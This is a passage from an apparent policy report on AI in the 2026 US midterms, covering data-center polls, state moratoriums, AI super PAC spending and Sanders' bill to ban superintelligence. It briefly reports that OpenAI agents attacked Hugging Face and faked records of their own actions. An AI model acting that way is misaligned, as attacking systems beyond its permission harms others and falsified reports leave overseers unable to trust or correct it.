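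Comparing figures from different pollsters is risky. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71 percent opposition in March, when Annenberg found 49 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from people with no firm opinion. In Annenberg's summer survey, 25 percent said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, while almost everyone in the Gallup and Fox polls took a side.

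Poll results also depend on how data centers are described. In May, the Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 49 percent of respondents favored a data center in their community and 40 percent opposed one. Its interviewers had first described data centers as powering internet service "used for everything from remote work, education, and telehealth to streaming services", according to its published questionnaire (Napolitan News Service, 2026). The question did not mention AI.

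Some people evidently supported a pause in data center construction without opposing a data center near their home. In a poll by the firm Milltown, 38 percent would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose one, but 49 percent backed a temporary ban on construction and only 16 percent opposed the ban, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Only 8 percent of the opponents knew of a data center near them.

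By October, 63 percent of respondents in a CNBC poll did not want a data center nearby and 13 percent would support one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Location | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Adults | Local area | About 25% | 71% |
| Napolitan | May 5–6 | 1,000 registered voters | Your community | 49% | 40% |
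| Fox News | June 12–15 | 1,002 registered voters | Their area | 32% | 67% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | Their area | 14% | 61% |
| Milltown | Published June 22 | National sample | Near their home | 38% | 34% |
| Fox News | Published July 27 | Voters | Their area | 30% | 70% |
| Heatmap | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | Near their community | Not reported | 75% |
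| CNBC | Published October 24 | Voters | Nearby | 13% | 63% |

Apart from Napolitan and Milltown, most of the polls show a large majority against local data centers, and that was enough for candidates in both parties to act on.

### Opposition to the buildings and fear of AI

Unlike those questions, the Annenberg surveys covered fear of AI itself, and the answers barely changed while opposition to local data centers rose 12 points. The share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, which is not a statistically significant difference. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68 percent. Growing fear of AI therefore cannot explain the growing opposition to data centers, though existing fear may explain some of it. The interviews ended on July 19, two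 days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the results do not reflect any alarm the news caused.

People who used AI often were less worried about its effect on the country. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54 percent expected a negative effect, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. But 60 percent of the heaviest users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64 percent of nonusers. By contrast, a Fox News survey in June found that 54 percent of people who used AI at least weekly favored having data centers in their area.

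In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain in their own words why they objected. Half mentioned the resources the centers use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land and the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI.

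An experiment at the University of Virginia suggests that AI plays a larger part in opposition to data centers than the Gallup answers imply. Researchers compared reactions to data centers with reactions to warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. They concluded that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of those other facilities, but that with data centers they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large", according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). Sharmin Hossain of West Philadelphia said "We're scared of AI" in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), and also objected to companies pushing AI into every piece of technology she owned.

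Disapproving of the AI industry is different from fearing that its products will escape control. A voter may resent billionaires, expect layoffs and dislike chatbots without believing that AI could kill anyone.

The best poll for separating these worries came out on October 21. In a survey by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, about two thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, as ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The pollsters also asked which dangers of AI people considered a high risk:

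- 73 percent chose AI hacking secure computer systems.
- 65 percent chose the elimination of many jobs.
- 62 percent chose people losing the ability to make decisions without AI.
- 33 percent chose human extinction, including 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans.

People who saw a high risk of extinction could make up at most about half of the opponents of new data centers, so the rest must have had other reasons. But a third of the public saw such a risk, and the hacking figure shows that many voters worried about something close to the summer's incidents. Sanders had a potential audience for his warning, although most candidates were not speaking to that audience. In an AP-NORC poll that month, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That is perhaps the closest of these results to Sanders'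 view, but someone can think a technology is developing too fast without wanting it to stop.

### Ohio, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat trying to return to the Senate, spent millions of dollars on ads calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". The narrator of one said that Husted had "spent years aggressively recruiting data centers to the state". Husted had supported tax breaks for them as lieutenant governor. An April poll by Emerson College had found 55 percent of Ohioans against a data center near them and 27 percent in favor, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

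In an August memo, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which helps elect Republicans to the Senate, called the data center issue "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." The committee urged the industry to pay for a campaign defending itself, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026).

Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's Republican opponent in Michigan, called for a "pause" as Sanders did, but in construction rather than AI development. "I think we need to take a pause, probably," he said in explaining his one-year moratorium, so that people could get answers to their questions.

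In a Michigan House race, William Lawrence, a progressive activist who supported a moratorium, told viewers that "billionaires want to turn this whole field into a massive data center". The Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, replied in an ad that he had "stood up to my own party" by voting against tax money for data centers. He began airing it the day after campaigning with Speaker Johnson, who had called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect right now".

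In Pennsylvania, both candidates for governor attacked data centers, and each accused the other of supporting them. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, had said in June 2025 that he was "proud" of Amazon's $20 billion investment in the state. His Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers and ran an ad about "data centers in our backyards". In August Shapiro signed an executive order with what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation", and he ran an ad calling Garrity the "number one fan of data centers". Garrity could afford only a small fraction of the airtime he bought.

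Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, opened an ad with someone typing "Why is my electric bill going up?" into a chatbot. The chatbot blames data centers and the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Less than a year earlier, Abbott had boasted that a $40 billion investment by Google made Texas "the epicenter of AI development". Over the summer he announced standards for water and electricity use, called for an end to some tax breaks, and ordered that data centers seeking permits be audited before they could go ahead. He said the developers had "basically dug their own graves". Hinojosa called his change of course "an election time political ploy".

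The timing supports her, but the governor's policy did change, even if the motive was to win votes. Few Republicans went as far as Chuck Gray, who won a House primary in Wyoming after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, Axios reported.

### The case for data centers

President Trump kept defending data centers while candidates in his party backed away from them. He said in August that if he were a mayor or governor, he would "absolutely want" one, because "the jobs are enormous" and so were the taxes. He conceded that the industry needed "a little public relations help".

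The tax argument is the better of the two. Louisiana's economic development agency expects Meta's project in Richland Parish to bring in nearly $1 billion in tax revenue over five years, along with $1.3 billion in construction wages. Chris Clark, head of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, said that a data center under construction where he lives would generate more property tax value than all the county's residents combined. He also described a rural community in south Georgia that had lost its largest employer and 70 percent of its tax base and was trying to attract a data center. These figures come from people whose job is to attract investment, and the tax breaks reduce the gain. Still, the money could matter a great deal to a community like that.

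The jobs are mostly temporary. Fortune (2025) noted that data centers create plenty of work during construction but much less once running, and Desjardins and Anderson report that they create fewer local jobs than the industry's advocates claim. Clark himself presented the small workforce as an advantage, saying it puts no strain on housing or schools.

The building trades unions value data centers for the construction jobs. Their members work on many of the largest projects, and their national leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen. Levy reports that union members often answer residents' complaints at crowded council meetings, which technology executives rarely do.

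In March, the administration responded to complaints about electricity by announcing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. Signatories include Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The pledge addresses the right complaint, but it is voluntary. Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said of the administration's plans that "the enforcement mechanisms are so weak".

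### Maine's moratorium and the governor's veto

In April, Maine's Democratic-controlled legislature passed LD 307, a bill to pause most data center construction until November 2027. No other state had come as close to a pause. In a University of Massachusetts Lowell poll, 72 percent of Maine voters opposed data center construction. According to Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards*, Governor Janet Mills, then running for the Senate, was expected to sign the bill.

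Mills vetoed the data center moratorium because the bill would block one project with strong local support. But she accepted the principle, writing that a moratorium would be "appropriate given the impacts of massive data centers in other states", according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation.

The project was on the site of a former paper mill. When the mill closed in 2023, the town of fewer than 5,000 people lost hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue. Nobody spoke for or against the data center when it came up for a vote, and local authorities approved it unanimously.

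Exempting that one site would have met Mills' stated objection, so her veto is weak evidence against moratoriums in general. It does show that a moratorium popular across a state can fail because one town wants the data center. New York avoided a legislative fight in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year ban on large data centers herself.

Mills's reasons for liking the idea and her reason for rejecting the bill concerned the environment, electricity rates and a town's economy, not whether AI was dangerous.

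### What a construction halt would do to AI development

Training a more advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, but it does not always require a new data center. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on existing computers, so a construction halt imposed that spring would not have prevented the attack.

| | Construction moratorium | Pause in AI development |
|---|---|---|
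| What stops | New data centers | Work on more advanced AI systems |
| What can continue | Training new models on existing computers | Building data centers to run existing models |
| Who could impose it | Local, state or federal government | The companies or the federal government |
| Effect on neighbors' complaints | Prevents new sites, leaves existing ones | Little direct effect |

Companies would have several ways around a halt. About 12,000 data centers operate worldwide, roughly half of them in the United States, according to Mathur and Sharma. Many were not built for AI, but a company short of computing power could move some of its machines from serving customers to training models. It could also put faster chips into its existing buildings or find training methods that need less computing. Sanders' federal bill would block some of these options by banning upgrades as well as construction.

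A state moratorium sends developers to other states, and a national one would send some abroad unless the law also restricted chip exports, as Sanders' bill does.

A long national halt would still slow AI down. Demand for computing would keep growing while the supply in the United States grew much more slowly, and companies would have to choose between serving customers and training their next models. A halt would also affect the companies financially, according to Brookings, because they have invested hundreds of billions of dollars expecting rapid growth. Someone who wants a pause could therefore reasonably support a construction halt as a second-best measure. But the proposals winning votes were much weaker than a national halt. Local opposition had stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects by October, according to the National Security Institute, while five companies expected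 to spend over $700 billion on American data centers in 2026.

A pause in development would do just as little for the people at the council meetings. Companies would still want data centers to run the models they already sell, and those buildings would use the same water and electricity.

Sanders could not assume that opponents of data centers supported his letter. In CNBC's October poll, nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. But only 29 percent of them would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose one.

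Companies could also win over some opponents. Chalfant reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (2026) that support for statewide moratoriums softened when companies committed to paying for their electricity and reducing local environmental damage. Those commitments would have given voters who feared losing control of AI no reason to change sides.

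## Election spending by the AI industry and its critics

In 2026, AI companies, their executives and their investors put a lot of money into super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One large network wanted light federal rules, while its rival wanted stronger safety rules.

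### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future came first, in August 2025, with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, Stan reports. It raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

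*The Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, said the group aimed "to quash a philosophical debate" about the risk of AI overpowering humanity. That is roughly the debate Sanders wants Congress to have. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes a more practical goal of blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

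Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It consists of several super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Amodei, one of the three men Sanders wrote to in August, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. In February Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing regulation.

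*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic bars the nonprofit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to one of its network's super PACs in a single reporting period, according to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026). Even if none of that came from Anthropic, the restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a large gift for other work frees the rest of a nonprofit's money for campaigns.

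One of Meta's own committees, the American Technology Excellence Project, set aside tens of millions of dollars to support tech-friendly candidates and oppose new AI laws, according to IBTimes UK. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than $20 million in AI money that had gone to state races by August, most of it from Meta and Google (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). National totals usually omit this money because they rely on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which covers only federal races.

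Several smaller groups also took part. Tech workers backed the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for strong safety rules and had less than $400,000 in July. A conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, ran an ad in the Kansas Senate race that promoted AI but warned that politicians like Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Molly White is an independent researcher whose tracker, Tech Influence Watch, is also the source of Stan's $79 million.

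The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, treats both camps as one industry buying influence. In Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), gifts from Anthropic count alongside those from Andreessen and Horowitz. Published totals vary a great deal:

| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Over $140 million | Raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates, by their own account | Axios |
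| June | $16.6 million | Spent by Public First's super PACs on congressional races | WYSU |
| July | About $31 million | Cash held by Leading the Future, from FEC filings | Axios |
| August | $107 million raised, $55.5 million spent | AI-focused PACs in federal races | Arizona Capitol Times |
| September 29 | Over $180 million | Given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
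| October 29 | $50.7 million | Spent by the two big networks in primaries, from FEC records | Sledge |
| November 5 | $79 million | Spent by AI super PACs on House and Senate races | Stan |

Most of the variation comes from confusing money given with money spent. Leading the Future's own figure for April is also higher than the amount all AI-focused PACs had raised by August, so it probably includes pledges or gifts to affiliated groups that do not file as super PACs.

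### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the June Democratic primary effectively decided the winner.

By Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using FEC records, puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Either way, the AI networks spent considerably more supporting Bores than opposing him. He narrowly lost, finishing second of five candidates.

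The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored Bores' AI law, the RAISE Act, and had also criticized the tech industry, according to a news article reposted by Encode, an advocacy group. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but another supporter of the law won. Its spokespeople did not comment on the result. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took the silence as an admission: "I think they know they were not responsible for it."

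Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores' backers had hoped to say they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Bores thought the attack had at least "served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's reporting.

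Elsewhere, the AI networks usually kept AI out of their advertising. A Leading the Future affiliate promoted Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. The Tech Oversight Project had collected over 175 ads by August, and its researchers said most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. A voter who saw such an ad could not easily hold its sponsor's views on AI against the candidate, and the candidate's victory would be very weak evidence of what voters thought of AI.

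### Graham in South Carolina

Leading the Future became cautious after the Bores race. In the article Encode reposted, a person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Sledge found in late October that the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

South Carolina's Senate race was the largest exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. White puts AI spending in support of Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won.

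The nickname suggests that Graham's association with the industry was a liability, but the result does not show how much it hurt him. Republicans lost Senate seats in several states that night, as Democrats won both chambers. Ken Paxton lost in Texas, where White lists cryptocurrency money but none from AI groups.

### Sanders' case against super PACs

Sanders was already attacking this kind of spending before his August letter. On May 20 he introduced the Abolish Super PACs Act (State and Federal Communications, *The Abolish Super PACs Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*, 2026), and Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania led the effort in the House. The bill would limit an individual's contributions to a super PAC to $5,000 a year. Seventeen other House members cosponsored it, but the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Lee to Introduce Bill to Abolish Super PACs*, names no other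 senator.

The *Abolish Super PACs Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, disputes a 2010 federal appeals court ruling that struck down limits on contributions to groups that spend independently of candidates. The court reasoned that such spending cannot corrupt a candidate who has no part in it. According to the bill's findings, the court "wrongly treated contributions as expenditures". An advertisement bought without a candidate's knowledge may not be a bribe, but a donor could still promise a large contribution to a super PAC supporting the candidate in return for a favor.

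That argument is serious, but the cap would last only if the courts accepted it, because Congress cannot overrule a constitutional decision with an ordinary law. The bill covers only political committees, so Andreessen could presumably still buy advertisements himself, and some of the money would probably move to nonprofits. The cap would start in the calendar year after enactment, so even immediate passage would not have affected the midterms.

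So Sanders also asked the Democratic Party to act on its own. Common Dreams reported that earlier in the year he and five Democratic senators, including Warren and Van Hollen, had urged party leaders to require primary candidates to renounce super PACs funded by billionaires and corporations. On August 9, the day before the AI letter, he asked party leaders to ban super PACs from Democratic primaries. (Common Dreams dates this request to August 10.) His main example was the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby that had spent $30 million in the Michigan primary trying to defeat El-Sayed, and he also named AI and cryptocurrency groups. The party had taken no concrete action by then.

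A ban on super PACs is difficult because a party can make rules for its candidates but can't easily stop independent groups from buying airtime. If Bores had sworn off super PACs, he might have lost Public First's $15 million and still faced $8 million in attacks from Leading the Future.

Sanders accepted a version of this problem for general elections, using the same reasoning the AI companies use against slowing down alone. "You can't allow Democratic candidates to be outspent 50 to 1," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post.

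Sanders also blames campaign money for how little Congress has done about AI. In an op-ed, he wrote that the industry had "already spent more than $185 million to make sure government does nothing" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*). On the Senate floor, he said its super PACs were trying to defeat "candidates who dare to suggest that AI should be seriously regulated" (GovInfo).

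The $185 million is much more than AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole election cycle. It is close to the Campaign Legal Center's total for contributions, which includes money for Public First and its allies. Some of the money Sanders describes as buying inaction was meant to elect people who would regulate AI.

### Winning races and causing wins

After the election, many commentators concluded that the industry had wasted its money. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in *In These Times*, argues that the technology companies and executives who spent hundreds of millions "in large part" lost. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though Stan reports that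 most Republicans backed by either camp lost. Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Figures quoted for AI election spending often include cryptocurrency spending. White counted twelve competitive general election races called by November 4, in which the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing-side total was cryptocurrency money spent against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. The AI money she lists in the nine lost races totals about $7 million, less than a tenth of what AI super PACs spent that cycle. Nearly $1 million of that $7 million came from Public First, to support a Republican in an Alabama primary.

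These losses are too small a part of the spending to justify the phrase "almost nothing". But the industry's side did badly in the few close races it entered. White lists two clear wins among the twelve, but nearly all the money in Nebraska came from cryptocurrency, and the AI money in Colorado's 8th District came from Public First and another group that focuses on regulating AI.

By the summer, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Fortune concluded in late June that AI companies were getting "very little in return" from 35 elections. Both descriptions can be true, because a group can back winning candidates who would nearly all have won without its help.

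Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, boasted of a success rate of about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money went to losing candidates. White's *Election results* tracker gives the combined primary figures for both industries.

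| Spender | Races counted | Preferred side won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Primaries with a candidate it backed, by summer | 25 of 26 |
| Public First | Races with a candidate it backed, by summer | 10 of 11 |
| AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | Primaries for seats on the November ballot | 80 of 88 |
| Fairshake | All races, by its own count | 86 of 93 |
| Fairshake | Competitive races only | 10 of 18 |
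| AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | Competitive general election races called by November 4 | 2 of 12, with 1 mixed |

Measuring the money's effect would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it. A group may have a high win rate only because it backs favorites, and a low rate doesn't prove its money was useless, since groups also send large sums to struggling candidates, some of whom might otherwise have lost by more. Comparing similar candidates with and without AI money would help, but candidates who attract it differ from the others in many ways, including their chances of winning.

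Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* page generally treats a goal as achieved if a supported candidate wins or an opposed one loses. By that rule, Leading the Future succeeded in the Bores race in New York, although the winner supported the law the group opposed. Bores lost narrowly, so the $8 million in attacks could well have decided who won the seat, but it may not have changed much about how the seat's holder will vote on AI.

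### Lawmakers nobody attacked

White argued before the primary that one junior member of Congress would hardly matter to AI regulation. She said the super PACs were mainly "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a position on it, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Election results would not show this effect if, for example, a senator dropped a bill after watching what happened to Bores. The Campaign Legal Center similarly argues that large donations influence both who gets elected and what officials do in office.

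This is the most plausible way the money could have mattered, and also the hardest to check. It depends on lawmakers believing the industry can beat them, and Bores' close second place, his opponent's views and the defeat in South Carolina all gave them less reason to believe it. In Utah, Republican state lawmaker Doug Fiefia campaigned against AI super PAC money and won election to the state senate. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

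Donations can also buy access without any threat. Tech Influence Watch lists $108,887 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Speaker Johnson and $104,300 to Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Khanna received $97,367, and much of that is probably because his district is in Silicon Valley. The donations evidently did not stop him from signing the letter asking Johnson for hearings.

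Campaign money is at best a partial explanation for Congress's inaction. Leading the Future wanted Congress to pass a national law overriding state AI rules, and Congress had not done so by the election. The 60-vote rule and disagreements within both parties would have made any large AI bill difficult to pass even if the industry had spent nothing. But stalemate benefits a company that mainly fears strict federal rules, and a modest amount of money may be enough to prolong it. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, enough for two more efforts the size of its campaign against Bores.

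## From the letter to a bill banning superintelligence

Amodei and OpenAI's Brockman both put money into the campaign, but neither their companies nor Meta appears to have replied publicly to Sanders' letter. The nearest thing to a reply was a comment from Anthropic, which addressed the incidents Sanders had cited but not a pause. The company said that closer monitoring of its test systems and more alignment research could overcome such risks, according to 鲍's *美参议员桑德斯致信OpenAI、Anthropic和Meta*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

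OpenAI and Anthropic answered Casar's letters within about three weeks, though incompletely. They could answer some of his questions and leave others, but Sanders had made a demand, and a public reply would have meant either agreeing to stop or refusing a senator who was quoting the company's own safety policy. It was easier not to reply, and the companies faced no consequences for staying silent.

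By September 3, both companies had endorsed the idea of a government mechanism to slow the industry down, according to a *Washington Post* passage that Common Dreams quoted. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it "a rare moment when the major AI labs agree on something so critical", though he added that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. This position is much closer to what the employees had asked for in *Pacing the Frontier* than to Sanders' letter, since a company can support an industry-wide mechanism and keep working at full speed until it exists.

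Meta said the least of the three. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over AI that improves itself without constraint. This is close to Sanders' premise, but Wang was not replying to him.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI released Astra 24 days after the letter, on September 3. Brockman said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. AGI usually means AI that can equal human reasoning in every area.

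Sanders' letter had asked OpenAI to stop developing more advanced AI. The company released its most advanced model two days after concluding that the model met the Critical threshold for cyber capability. If the letter is taken at face value, the release was a refusal. In an interview that same week, just before the release, Altman said "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", which seems inconsistent with releasing such a model.

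OpenAI could answer that it had followed its own *Preparedness Framework* and had begun restricting work on Astra three days before Sanders wrote his letter. By that account, the company had already paused for its own reasons and resumed when it judged the safeguards ready.

Both readings can be right, because Sanders combined two demands. *Sen. Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of the Axios story, quotes him telling the executives to "stand by your words" and, in the next sentence, to pause. OpenAI's words allowed it to start again, so it could stand by them and still turn Sanders down. Whether the safeguards were good enough remains open, and under the framework OpenAI decides that for itself.

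Releasing a finished model is also different from developing a more advanced one. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned training run, which Casar had noted in his second letter, came closer to what Sanders wanted than any delay to Astra. On September 3, Sanders and Casar wrote that none of the companies had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words". This was only slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the company had chosen both the length of its pause and the terms for ending it.

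### Announcement, briefing and introduction

Sanders and Casar made that complaint while announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on the day Astra came out. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill was a bigger step for Casar than for Sanders, because in August Casar had asked for hearings and records but not a general pause.

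There was no bill to read yet. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, called it "forthcoming", although some outlets reported that day that he and Casar had introduced it. On September 9 Sanders was still promising he would "soon be introducing" it, Common Dreams reported. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Casar again called for hearings. Paul Williams, who runs the think tank Center for Public Enterprise, pointed out that the Senate committee in charge of technology had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months.

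Since no committee was going to hold a hearing, Sanders arranged his own briefing for senators, held at the Capitol on September 16, according to a photo caption in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A week earlier, Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) had listed Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra on the program. The press coverage does not seem to name the senators who came, so it is hard to tell whether Sanders reached anyone who did not already agree with him. The day before the briefing, he had spoken at a conference on AI that Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, also attended. Bannon had already sided with Sanders against data centers.

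The bill's text came out on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that Sanders and Casar introduced the bill that day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) said only that the two had unveiled an "as-yet unnumbered" proposal. Each chamber numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it, then refers it to a committee. Coverage up to early December mentions no number, committee or other sponsors. Sanders and Casar probably filed the bill on September 23 or soon after, but nothing suggests that either chamber acted on it.

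Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Their position went well beyond *Pacing the Frontier*, which had asked only for the means to slow down, but they were far fewer than its signers.

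Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary". Democrats considering presidential runs in 2028 were also choosing milder measures. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before the bill came out, and Newsom had just signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

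### What the bill would ban

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The scope of the ban depends on how the bill defines the term, and the sponsors changed that definition between September 3 and September 23.

Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence in two ways. An AI system would count if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

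The word "match" was a mistake, or at least made the bill much broader than its title suggests. AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most of the field calls AGI, and superintelligence is supposed to come after that. If Brockman was right about Astra, the September 3 wording would have outlawed a product that OpenAI released the same day.

In the final text, as Stan describes it, a system has to outperform humans in most domains or tasks. The second test became the ability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence. Somebody would still have to decide how to count domains, and it would be hard to classify a model that outperforms people at mathematics, programming and law but can't run a small shop for a month.

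The bill also covers what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Accounts differ on what would happen to a model that had one. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the regulator would watch for. In the September 3 summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that a company could keep its model after removing them.

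OpenAI's agents had faked records of their own actions during the summer, so at least one existing system could already deceive people. A flat ban on systems with the ability to deceive might cover much of the current industry, while a duty to find and remove that ability would be a demanding but fairly familiar kind of safety rule.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face losing the right to do business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill goes further than the pledges Sanders quotes, though the sponsors say it "holds these frontier labs to their words". All three companies had promised to stop under certain conditions, but none of the pledges he quotes is a promise never to build superintelligence.

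### The pause and what would end it

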